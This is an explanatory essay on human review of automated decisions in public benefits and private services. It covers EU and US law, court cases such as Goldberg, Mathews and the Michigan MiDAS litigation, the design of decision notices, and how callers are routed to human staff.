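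Routine agreement with the software is hard to interpret. In the example, 92% of the stops are right, so even a perfect reviewer would agree with the software 92% of the time. A good reviewer who finds 60% of the errors and never reverses a correct stop would agree 95.2% of the time. The clerk with 20 seconds agrees 99.9% of the time. An agreement rate above 95% therefore proves little without some evidence of what the reviewer read and how long the review took.

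### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The change would turn the article from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, according to the campaign group EDRi (2026). Automation could also count as "necessary" under the exception for contracts even if a person could do the job equally well, which an organisation may struggle to argue at present.

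There is a reasonable case for this change. A person could in principle make almost any decision, so under a strict reading of "necessary" the exception would almost never apply. But the proposed wording would make the exception much broader. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that if necessity depends on how a company designs its service, automation becomes lawful "simply because the business model depends on it". She works for EDRi, which opposes the change.

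Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposal to the Uber case. On their analysis, which Turki summarises, it would strengthen Uber's position by letting the company argue that automated fraud detection was necessary to its contracts with drivers, even if a person could have made the decision. No court has tested that argument. The drivers would keep their rights under the article's third paragraph, including the right to human intervention. In practice, a person would therefore become involved after the decision instead of before it, and only for drivers who ask.

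The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem to have resisted part of this. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a Council compromise appeared to have dropped the change to the article's basic structure. A later draft again included a right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. That June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) listed the GDPR simplifications in the presidency's text and did not include automated decisions, which is weak evidence that the change had shrunk. The two amendments are separable, so a law could keep the right and still let a company call automation necessary when a clerk could have decided.

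The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It still has to settle a final text with the European Parliament, which had not yet adopted its own position then, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The proposal was still before Parliament in mid-November. Until a new law applies, organisations have to follow Article 22 as it stands.

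Other laws set a lower threshold. The American budget office's 2025 memorandum covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision, and Colorado's statute covers software that materially influences one. An organisation could avoid having to work out which decisions qualify by offering a review to everyone who receives an adverse decision, whether a person or software made it. Someone refused by a clerk who copied a score needs that review as much as someone refused automatically. The organisation would have to pay for more reviews, but it would have no reason to disguise how it makes decisions.

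### Before the stop or after it

American constitutional law has the most developed reasoning about when a human must be involved in a decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged how the city stopped their welfare payments. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility discussed it with the recipient and then consulted a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient got seven days' notice and could ask a higher official, in writing, to review the decision. Recipients could get a full hearing only after their payments had stopped.

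The Supreme Court ruled five to three that the hearing must take place before benefits are stopped, because a recipient cut off by mistake could lose "the very means by which to live" while waiting for an appeal. The court required timely notice with reasons, a chance to speak and to question adverse witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker who had not taken part in the decision under review. It considered written objections inadequate because many recipients could not write well enough to make their case.

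Justice Black, dissenting, predicted that the ruling would hurt the people it was meant to help. He argued that if the government could not stop a payment quickly, it would investigate new claimants exhaustively before paying them anything. He had no figures, but the worry is sound, because a safeguard for people already in a programme can make it harder for others to enter.

Joan's benefit depends on her having a low income, so *Goldberg* fits her case closely. The agency should have offered her a hearing before 1 April and kept paying her until it ended. A letter with a phone number would probably not be enough if calling it could not get her a hearing. The ruling would not help her against a private lender or employer, because constitutional due process binds only governments.

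Six years later the court declined to extend the rule. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after a state agency reviewed a questionnaire and his medical reports. He had been able to respond in writing, but an oral hearing was available only after the payments had stopped. The court found this sufficient, by six votes to two, and set out three factors for deciding how much process a person is due:

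- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the safeguard would take

The court said that Eldridge's benefits did not depend on financial need, and that doctors' reports were more reliable than the disputed facts and witnesses typical of welfare cases. It accepted that he might wait more than a year for a decision after a hearing. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that the family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the parents and children were sleeping in one bed. The risk of error was also in dispute. Officials had reversed 58.6% of the decisions that reached the hearing stage, but only 3.3% of all decisions. Using the lower figure as the error rate assumes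 that everyone who did not appeal was correctly refused.

At the agency with 10,000 proposed stops a month, each of the 800 wrong stops costs someone $1,800 before an appeal succeeds, which is 60 days of payments at $30 a day. A half-hour review before each stop costs $15 and catches 60% of the errors. Reviewing all 10,000 therefore costs $150,000 a month and prevents 480 wrong stops, or $864,000 in wrongly withheld payments.

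While the reviewers work, though, the agency keeps paying the 9,200 people it is right to stop. That costs $276,000 for each day of delay. Lawyers sometimes write the comparison as a formula, which the court itself did not do. Let *L* be the loss from a wrong stop, *r* the share of all stops that the review corrects, *c* the cost of a review, *e* the error rate, *b* the daily payment and *t* the delay in days. The review pays for itself when

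*r* × *L* > *c* + *t* × (1 − *e*) × *b*

For each proposed stop, a review saves 4.8% of $1,800, or $86.40, and costs $15 plus $27.60 for each day of delay. It therefore costs more than it saves if the delay is longer than about 2.6 days.

Whether an agency can meet that limit depends largely on when the software flags cases. The reviews take 5,000 hours a month, enough work for about 31 people. If the stops arrive evenly, 31 reviewers can clear each day's cases that day. If the software runs one comparison a month, just before payday, the last cases wait four weeks and the average wait is about 15 days, a delay that costs $4.1 million. An agency that pays monthly could run the comparison just after payday instead. Most reviews would then finish before the next payment was due, and the delay would cost very little.

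The calculation gives a dollar the same weight whether a claimant or the agency loses it, which is hard to defend. Someone just under the income limit may lose her flat for lack of $1,800, while the state spreads the same loss over millions of taxpayers. The calculation also counts a wrong stop as a loss of $1,800 but leaves out the $1,800 the agency keeps. If every dollar counted equally, the two would cancel out and no review would ever be worth its cost. The agency's gain is left out only because the agency has no right to the money, so the calculation already depends on a judgment about entitlement.

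Small changes in the assumptions move the result a good deal.

| Change to the example | Longest delay that pays for itself |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 days |
| A wrongly stopped person's dollar counts double | 5.7 days |
| The agency later recovers half of what it overpays during the delay | 5.2 days |
| A quarter of the wrongly stopped people never appeal, and each loses a year's payments | 6.5 days |
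| Back payment repairs all but $600 of each loss | 0.5 days |

The assumption about people who never appeal is probably the most realistic, because when Social Security offices closed, applications fell sharply among people who would have needed an appeal. The last row is the best argument for leaving human review until after the decision, but it works only if the back payment arrives and the person can get by until then. Jerry Mashaw, a professor of administrative law, objected in 1976 that the court's method leaves out dignity and equality, and no weighting of the dollars would fully answer that objection.

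A review of the file would also miss an error like the one in Joan's case, which the agency can find only by asking her. The agency could instead write to all 10,000 people before payday and keep paying anyone who disputes the stop until a hearing 20 days later. If 1,000 people dispute it, 600 of them correctly, and each hearing costs $60, the agency prevents $1,080,000 of wrongful loss. It spends $60,000 on hearings and overpays the other 400 people by a total of $240,000, which leaves a gain of $780,000. The file review would gain only $714,000, even with no delay. If the letter is so unclear that only 200 of the 600 wrongly stopped people reply, while the 400 correctly stopped people still do, the gain from writing to people falls to $84,000.

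A decision to stop medical cover needs a person to review it before it takes effect, because an appeal may come too late. Omega Young's appeal succeeded the day after she died, and no back payment could repair that. But when a bank suspects that a card has been stolen, its software should block the payment at once, because the money may be gone by the time anyone looks. The bank should then let the customer get the card working again within minutes. Uber could make a similar case for suspending a driver's account when it suspects fraud, but hardly for closing it permanently before anyone has heard the driver's side.

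### Is there a right to a human decision?

So far the human reviewer has been a means of catching errors. Some people think that a person is owed a human decision whatever the error rate. A simple version of the argument goes like this:

1. Anyone facing a consequential decision is owed an accurate result, a hearing with reasons, and attention to their own circumstances.
2. A human decision-maker provides these things and software does not.
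3. No other safeguard can make up the difference.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines arguments for a right to a human decision and concludes that none of them supports a general right (*A Right to a Human Decision*, 2020).

The evidence supports him on accuracy. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) compared expert judgment with statistical methods across 136 studies and found the statistical methods about 10% more accurate on average. Human review can also add errors. In the benefits example, the reviewers correct 480 wrong stops, but if they also reverse more than 5.2% of the 9,200 correct ones, the total number of mistakes rises. Arguably, though, overpaying someone for a few months is a less serious mistake than leaving someone unable to pay rent.

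The studies also compare predictions that people and formulas make from information about a case. They don't show which is better at discovering that the information belongs to someone else.

Hearings and reasons depend less on humans than they seem to. An official may send a standard paragraph and be unable to say why he decided as he did, while software can accept evidence and print the factors it used. Much depends on what evidence the software accepts and whether it can act on it. Joan's phone menu took her input and could do nothing with it. If a language model could read the warehouse's letter, confirm it with the employer and correct the record, Joan would get most of what she wants from a hearing without a human. That is a real concession to Huq, though the agency would have to give the model powers it did not give its own phone staff.

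A human decision-maker can consider a fact that a model's designers never thought to record, provided the rules allow it. An applicant whose strongest point is such a fact gains nothing from a model that uses more characteristics. But having a human decide does not guarantee individual attention. A landlord who distrusts young men with motorbikes also judges by group membership, and uses one crude characteristic where a model might use forty.

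Huq would instead give people an enforceable "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". In the narrow statistical sense, a system is calibrated if its probabilities come true at the stated rate, so that of all the people it rates 92% likely to be ineligible, 92% are. Huq uses the phrase more broadly, to cover unfairness and discrimination as well. Unlike individual appeals, fixing the system helps everyone, including people too tired or ill to complain. But the agency in the example could correctly give each of the 10,000 people a 92% chance of being ineligible and still stop 800 of them wrongly, with nothing in the scores to show which 800.

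*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest a decision, modeled on due process, in addition to regulation of the system as a whole. Software could then decide all 10,000 cases, and human reviewers would hear only the disputed ones. This makes the point about average accuracy much weaker. The software is correct on 92% of the stops overall, but in the example of the letters it is correct on only 400 of the 1,000 cases where people object. A reviewer with fresh evidence could easily do better on those cases, even if he would do worse on the whole 10,000.

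Kaminski and Urban also show that rights to contest vary widely. A law may set the steps and deadlines or leave them to the organisation, and it may or may not specify when the person should win. If it does neither, an agency could listen to Joan and change nothing. A more basic objection is that contesting takes time and confidence, so the right will mostly serve people who have both. That is a reason to keep Huq's system-wide checks as well, and auditors could use the complaints to decide where to look.

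*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, 2019) defends human judgment by arguing that in a democracy, the people who judge should be open to judgment themselves. A juror can imagine standing trial one day, and that possibility makes the verdict an act of self-government among equals. Software cannot go to prison or lose its home, so on this view it lacks something a decision-maker should have, no matter how accurate it becomes.

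Many human decision-makers hardly meet that standard either. A well-paid official may never need the benefit he refuses. Someone facing a serious decision might also prefer a machine that errs in one case in a hundred to a sympathetic person who errs in eight, and it would be odd to insist on the person for her sake. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that their argument concerns the whole political community, and that their main example is the criminal jury, where the state's power over a person is greatest. Applying the argument to a quarterly comparison of wage records would require many clerks and gain little. It applies better to the tribunal that finally heard Joan, because its members could themselves lose their income or have another person's wages recorded as theirs.

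## Telling people what was decided and how to contest it

The tribunal could hear Joan's case only because she found out that she could appeal. People usually learn this from a notice, which is the letter or online message announcing an organisation's decision. If the notice goes to an old address, or people can't tell from it what went wrong, they are unlikely to use the phone line, the reviewers or the tribunal, however good those services are.

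In the example of the agency's letters to 10,000 people, an unclear letter cut the number of wrongly chosen people who replied from 600 to 200. If the staff who hear these disputes correct 80% of the errors, they fix 160 of those 200 cases. Training the staff to catch every error would raise that number to 200. Rewriting the letter to restore the 600 replies would raise it to 480, and would probably cost less.

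### What a usable notice contains

A reader who has to act on a notice needs rather more than the timely reasons that *Goldberg* required:

- the decision: what changes, by how much and from what date
- the facts behind it, with the source of each, so that she can compare them with what she knows
- what the software did, and whether an employee checked the result
- how to reach a person who can change the decision, with a case number and opening hours
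- the deadline as a calendar date, and what she can do if she misses it
- what happens to the benefit or service while she contests the decision

Joan's letter contained little of this:

> **Notice of determination**
>
> Your benefit ends on 1 April. Reason: income above the limit. You owe $1,920. Questions? Call 555-0100.

She can tell from this that the agency believes she has too much money, but not which money it counted. She might suspect a gift from her sister, or assume that the limit has changed. She doesn't know that she can ask for a hearing, so she calls the number and gets the menu with five options.

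An agency that wanted to hear about its mistakes could send this instead:

> **We plan to stop your benefit of $640 a month on 1 April. If you tell us by 31 March that you disagree, we will keep paying you until a hearing officer decides.** Northfield Storage reported paying you $7,900 between October and December, which is above the income limit, so we think we overpaid you $1,920 for those three months. Our software matched the employer's report to your Social Security number, and no employee has checked the match. If you never worked there or the amount is wrong, you can call 555-0142 on weekdays from 8 to 6 and give case number 4471, or tick the box below and post this page back. You do not need to send proof yet. A caseworker who can correct your record will call you within five working days. If you miss the deadline, you can still appeal, but you will need to tell us why you are late.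 If you lose at the hearing, you can appeal to the independent tribunal. You do not have to repay the $1,920 while we look at your case. If you lose, we may ask you to repay what we paid you after 1 April.

Joan would see the problem as soon as she read the employer's name. She could tick the box that evening, keep her April payment and ask the warehouse for a letter. The notice also helps someone who did work at Northfield and forgot to report it, because he can see that the agency is right and avoid a hearing. The notice's last paragraph may deter a few people with good cases, but leaving it out would be worse for those who lose.

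### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency sent people notices as vague as Joan's and demanded far more money. The agency came out of the recession owing the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to look for fraud. In a December 2020 ruling on a suit by five claimants, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, described how it worked:

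1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had declared. If the two did not match, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire.
2. She had 10 days to reply if she had opted for online messages, or 14 if she used paper. If she did not reply, the agency's rules treated her silence as intentional fraud. Some of the multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if she had indicated that she did not mean to give false information.
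3. The software, usually at night, issued two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, along with a bill.
4. If she did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded payment and then intercepted her tax refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took part of her wages.

The judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed rules that agency staff had written, and it could not determine whether anyone had meant to deceive.

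The questionnaire mentioned a question about eligibility but gave no facts. It warned of penalties for deliberate false statements, but not that failing to reply would count as one. The fraud notice gave only a conclusion: "Your actions indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information". The agency's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended giving the form a title that made clear it was about fraud, stating the amount at stake, and having an examiner review each decision the software proposed. It had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination".

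Many people never saw the notices. According to the trade magazine Government Technology, MiDAS went through cases dating back to 2007, so some people had stopped drawing benefits long before. A former claimant who had chosen online messages got a generic email asking her to check an account she no longer used. Others had moved. In November 2014 the post office returned a notice addressed to Michelle Davison. She gave the agency her new address in December, but it never resent the questionnaire and issued a fraud finding in January. She said she learned of the finding when the state took her tax refund. Her late appeal succeeded in May 2017.

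Login records make some of these accounts less certain. Somebody logged in as Patti Jo Cahoo 22 times between the first questionnaire and the fraud finding. She testified that she had probably seen the documents but might not have read them. That is believable, given how little information they contained, but it is hard to prove afterwards how a notice affected a particular reader.

The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. Cahoo's bill listed $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. The state's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year, according to the Wisconsin Law Review.

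When the state re-examined part of the caseload, it found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the review covered only some of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged, and the Associated Press (2017) reported that the 93% applied to cases the computer had decided. The agency has acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 people in such cases, Government Technology reported, and the error rate was lower in about 28,000 others where staff had some involvement. The Wisconsin Law Review gives a total of 40,000 people wrongly accused, out of more than 60,000 findings, which would still mean that about two in three were wrong. A claimant could also owe money without having committed fraud. Kristen Mendyk, another of the five, accepted that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake.

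The agency switched off automated fraud decisions in August 2015. The state settled a separate federal suit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, by agreeing to suspend collection and review the automated findings. The legislature later banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies.

In March 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held that the questionnaires and fraud notices were inadequate, and that two senior officials could not claim immunity. On appeal in 2023, the Sixth Circuit granted the officials immunity in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* without deciding whether the notices were constitutional. The judges thought that *Goldberg* did not clearly settle the case, because none of the four remaining plaintiffs had lost a benefit while receiving it, and the state had taken their money months or years after the notices. However, a delay between notice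 and collection protects only people who know that they have a debt to contest.

A suit in the state courts went further. Grant Bauserman saw his notice and appealed a $19,910 bill on time, but the agency took his tax refund before accepting that he owed nothing. Teddy Broe missed messages in his old online account, and the agency at first rejected his appeal as late. Both eventually got their money back. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people in their position could also sue the state for damages. The state then settled for $20 million. By the Ford School's count, those affected had waited nearly nine years.

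Bad notices also lead to disputes about deadlines. In another unemployment case, judges of the Michigan Court of Appeals (2023) disagreed over whether inadequate notices entitled Lillian Scott to appeal late.

### Formulas that people could not see

Joan could find the error from one fact, the name of an employer, but someone whose benefit is calculated by a formula may recognise every fact in the notice and still not know why the result is wrong.

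Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities an annual budget for care at home. The state calculated each budget from an assessment, the Inventory of Individual Needs. In a lawsuit that began in 2012, participants alleged cuts of up to 42% under a secret method, Courthouse News Service reported. In a notice that the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho quoted at length, the state gave the participant's budget and explained that it had calculated the amount from the inventory. A participant could not tell from this why his budget had fallen. The ACLU of Idaho, which represented the participants, writes in its account of the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, that the state called its formula a trade secret.

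The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho refused to approve the notice because it left people unable to challenge the cuts effectively. The federal appeal court upheld that decision in 2015. Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) summarises the ruling as holding that the Medicaid Act requires a notice to include the reasons for the action. The state also had to publish its formulas, so participants could now challenge the method itself. The court later found that the department "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* reports that the court's order against the cuts restored about $30 million a year in assistance, and that a settlement covering about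 4,000 people required a new way of setting budgets.

Arkansas made a similar change in January 2016. Nurses had used their own judgment to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed, but the state replaced this with an algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a set number of hours. Seven people sued, alleging that the switch had cut hours by an average of 43%, according to a summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the 2017 Arkansas Supreme Court decision that upheld a temporary order in their favour. The programme had about 8,000 people, according to *Seven individuals with disabilities continue the legal fight* (2017), by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas.

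The lawsuit also uncovered errors in the software. Colin Lecher reported in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (The Verge, 2018) that the software had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly and given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. A patient with cerebral palsy could have agreed with every answer on her assessment and still not found the mistake.

The Arkansas plaintiffs won on a narrower point than the Idaho participants did. A judge barred the algorithm in May 2018 because the state had not given the public adequate notice before adopting the rule, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The department responded with an emergency rule that same week. After it later adopted a new rule and the judge lifted his order, the Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the state's appeal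 as moot in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Womack, 2019). Public notice lets people object to a formula in advance, but it doesn't show a patient how the formula produced her hours of care.

### What the law requires by way of explanation

Under Article 15 of the EU's GDPR, people who ask are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decisions that Article 22 covers. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about a phone contract worth €10 a month (C-203/22). An Austrian operator had refused the contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although the customer's credit score was good, according to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

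The explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in the words of the judgment quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. It does not have to hand over the algorithm, and a page of equations would not satisfy the duty. The court suggested that a company might explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

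According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. Idaho's blanket claim of secrecy would fail under this approach. The right's weakness is its timing, because a company normally has a month to answer a request under Article 15 and can sometimes take three. Someone with 30 days to appeal may therefore get her explanation too late, unless the original notice gave the reasons.

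Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation even when a decision is only partly automated. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

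It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The duties for these high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a claimant could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the same chapter as the postponed duties, so 2 December 2027 is the safer date to rely on. Even then, Article 86 may not help someone like Joan, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. That would probably exclude MiDAS too.

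American law has no general equivalent. Lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, and Colorado's statute gives organisations 30 days after an adverse decision to send a disclosure.

### Whether explanations help people find errors

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system. When the system explained its answers, people were more likely to accept them, whether right or wrong.

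In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes and an AI system's suggested solutions. Explanations helped people catch more of the system's mistakes when checking a solution with the explanation was much easier than solving a hard maze themselves. This fits the difference between Joan's case and the ones in Idaho and Arkansas. Joan can check in a second whether she worked at Northfield Storage, but a patient with a list of forty weights has nothing to check them against.

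People affected by a decision may also like an explanation without being able to use it. Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people scenarios about loan applications. Explanations made the information people got seem fairer, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. An organisation could make its decisions seem fairer in both ways while still wrongly refusing the same people.

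The best evidence on the wording of official letters comes from a large field experiment in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (Bhargava and Manoli, 2015). Working with the researchers, the American tax authority sent different letters to 35,050 people who had not claimed a tax credit despite an earlier notice. Simpler letters, and letters that showed the possible payment more prominently, led many more people to claim. However, these people were claiming money and had not been accused of anything. None of these four experiments measured whether a better notice leads to more successful appeals. An agency could test this cheaply by randomly sending people one of two versions of its letter and comparing how many decisions they get reversed under each.

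### Whether detailed reasons help people cheat

Agencies and lenders sometimes object that people will use detailed reasons to game the system, and this worry is reasonable. If a notice revealed that the software ignores differences of less than $500 between reported and declared wages, some people would hide slightly less than that amount.

But most of what Joan needs to know wouldn't help someone commit fraud. Someone who hid a job at Northfield already knows he worked there, and he can't change the employer's report by reading about it. The income limit is public. The agency can therefore name the employer and the amount without revealing which discrepancies its software ignores. In the MiDAS litigation, the district judge applied the *Mathews* factors and concluded that the agency gained "little, if anything" by withholding its grounds for suspicion. Adding a basic reason to a standard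 form would also have cost little.

In the letter example, the clear letter gains $696,000 more than the unclear one, but cheating could reduce that gain. Suppose that a cheat who learns something useful from the letter draws another six months of payments, worth $5,400. Of the 9,200 people the agency is right to stop, 129, or 1.4%, would have to cheat this way to cancel out the gain.

The risk is greater where a decision depends on what people report about themselves. If an applicant for home care knew that one answer was worth ten extra hours a week, she might exaggerate it. The agency can check that answer more carefully, which it should do anyway if so much depends on it. Fraud detection is harder, because a bank that reveals which signal made it block an account may show a thief how to avoid the next block. The bank can still tell the customer which payment it blocked and ask whether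 she made it. If she contests the decision, an independent reviewer can examine the signal in confidence, much as the EU court requires for trade secrets.

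## Connecting the person to a human

A better notice gives Joan the right number to call. Whether the call helps her depends on where the agency lets callers leave the automated system, how it verifies their identity, what information its staff can see, and how many staff answer calls.

### Where the exit goes

Suppose Joan's agency gets 400 calls an hour and 40 of the callers need a person. If the opening prompt offers one, all 40 accept, and so do 20 callers with routine questions that the software could have answered. If callers hear about the option only after three failed attempts, 10 of the 40 hang up first and none of the routine callers ask for staff. Staff then answer 30 calls an hour instead of 60.

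Some of that saving is legitimate, since the 20 routine callers didn't need an employee. The agency can keep most of it without losing the other ten callers by telling everyone at the start, "The wait for a person is about three minutes. I can tell you your next payment date now." People with a simple question will often take the quick answer, and Joan can wait for an employee.

The option to reach a person should also work at every later step, because a caller may not realise that she needs one until the software has misunderstood her. On a phone line, pressing zero or saying "agent" should always connect her to a person. In a chat window, the button should be beside the text box, because a link on a separate help page is easy to miss for someone who is already lost.

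A phone system that takes voice commands also needs a key that callers can press to reach a person. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) found that five commercial systems got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved since then, but it may still fail to recognise "agent" when the caller has a stammer or a bad line.

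### What should trigger a transfer

Asking for a person should be enough to reach one. Many systems instead ask the caller for a reason and then offer to help with it, which can return her to the automated process she was trying to leave.

Some callers never ask for a person, because they don't know they can or because they believe the software has dealt with the problem. The agency can set the software to transfer a caller when it plays the same prompt twice, has no function for what the caller wants, or gets an answer that contradicts the record. Joan's call would have met all three conditions.

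A language model can also detect disputes, but it will miss some. If it identifies 90% of the 40 callers who need a person and wrongly flags 5% of the 360 who don't, it transfers 54 people an hour, 18 of them unnecessarily. The four callers it misses still need another way to reach a person.

The agency's own records are a more reliable signal. Once Joan enters her case number, the software can look up her case and find that it stopped her benefit last week and recorded a debt. The agency could send every caller with a recent adverse decision straight to a caseworker, whatever words the caller uses.

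Software can also choose which employee gets the call. *Conversational Platform* (2025), an advance notice to potential suppliers from the British Department for Work and Pensions, describes plans for an estimated £9 million system to guide callers to "the right agent first time". That would save callers a second queue. The system will still misdirect some calls, so staff need a quick way to transfer them.

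### Identity checks

The agency has good reason to confirm a caller's identity before reading out wages or changing the account it pays into, but much less reason to do so before listening. An agency employee can write down "the caller says she never worked at Northfield" without revealing anything, and can restart payments to the account already on file with little risk that a thief will profit. The strictest check can wait until a caller asks to change the bank details.

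The check should also avoid the facts in dispute, such as Joan's employer. She could give the case number from her letter instead. If the letter went to an old address, the agency could call her on a phone number it has held for years, or let her show her documents at a counter.

Colorado is an example of what can happen when people must pass an identity check first and have only one way to do it. In early 2021, when unemployment was high, the state began using a contractor, ID.me, to verify people who claimed unemployment benefits. Applicants typically photographed an identity document and then took a video selfie, which the software compared with the photograph. The White House cited this smartphone requirement in its Blueprint and said that many people lost access to benefits because of it.

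The requirement had nothing to do with whether applicants qualified. The Pew Research Center found that year that 85% of American adults owned a smartphone, but only 76% of those with household incomes under $30,000 did. A benefit for people who had lost their wages was therefore hardest to reach for those with the least money. People whom the software failed to match could video call an ID.me employee. This was a human fallback, but House investigators reported in 2022 that average waits had exceeded four hours in some states, and people without a camera could not use it.

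Organised fraud against unemployment programmes was widespread during the pandemic, and Colorado would have lost a great deal of money if it had paid everyone on trust. A second way to prove identity would also have protected against this fraud. Some states have since let claimants take their documents to a post office.

The Social Security Administration nearly made a similar mistake in March 2025. It announced that people who could not verify their identity online would have to visit an office to make certain claims they could previously make by phone. The plan would have been hardest on people too ill to travel. After protests, the agency backed down within weeks and continued to accept these claims by phone.

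### Passing on the case

After a transfer, the employee often asks "How can I help you?", and the caller has to explain her problem again. To avoid this, the software should give the employee the disputed decision, the documents the caller has sent, the checks she has passed and what she has already said.

The system should pass on Joan's own words as well as a summary. A model that has processed thousands of income queries might shorten her complaint to "caller reports change in income", and the caseworker would then look for a pay slip. If he reads the summary back to her before he starts, she can correct it in a few seconds. She should also get a reference number that works in every channel, so that she does not have to start over if the call drops.

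When one employee passes the call to another, the first should stay on the line until the second has accepted it. This occupies both employees for a minute or two, but without it the caller may reach a closed department or another automated menu.

### Call-backs and hours

A call-back lets someone keep their place in the queue without staying on the line. This helps people who pay by the minute or can't stay on the phone at work, but it doesn't increase the number of calls staff can handle. If 13 employees can handle 65 calls an hour and 70 people call each hour, the agency falls behind by five calls an hour, whether callers wait on the line or for a call-back. Call-backs reduce the backlog only if calls later slow down enough for staff to catch up.

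Callbacks also fail easily. Many people don't answer unknown numbers, and a caseworker who tries once and then closes the case makes the problem worse. The agency should tell Joan roughly when it will call and from what number, try more than once, and leave a message with a direct way to return the call. A missed call should never count against her, as it did against claimants in Indiana.

Few agencies can staff a phone line all night, but the deadline to dispute a decision may fall when the line is closed. An old New York rule for cable television companies, *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 16 § 890.90*, offers a workable model. The company's line must accept calls around the clock, though an answering machine may take them after hours, and a trained employee must respond on the next business day. For a benefits agency, I would add a rule that a message left before midnight on the last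 day counts as a timely dispute.

### Other channels

Some people can't use the phone, and some have no other way to make contact. A deaf caller may use a relay service, in which an operator types what the other side says and speaks what the caller types. This is slower than speech, and an automated menu may time out before the operator has finished typing the options. American disability regulations require public bodies' automated phone systems to provide "effective real-time communication" with people who use relay services. That rule covers Joan's state agency, but many newer customer service laws do not.

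Other callers may need an interpreter, a text chat, or permission for a relative to speak for them. A counter is slow and expensive, but it serves people who have lost their phone, have no credit left or need someone to look at a document with them. It has to deal with disputes as well as new claims, though, and the counter where Joan first applied could not handle disputes.

### Social Security's phone agent

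The Social Security Administration put an automated voice agent on its national phone line in 2025. John McGing, a former employee of the agency, called on behalf of his son to ask how to avoid overpayments that the government might later take back. KFF Health News reported in August of that year that the voice agent kept giving him canned answers to general questions and that pressing keys did nothing. He reached an employee only after the software seemed to malfunction. Former officials told the outlet that the agency had tested the product under President Biden and judged it not ready.

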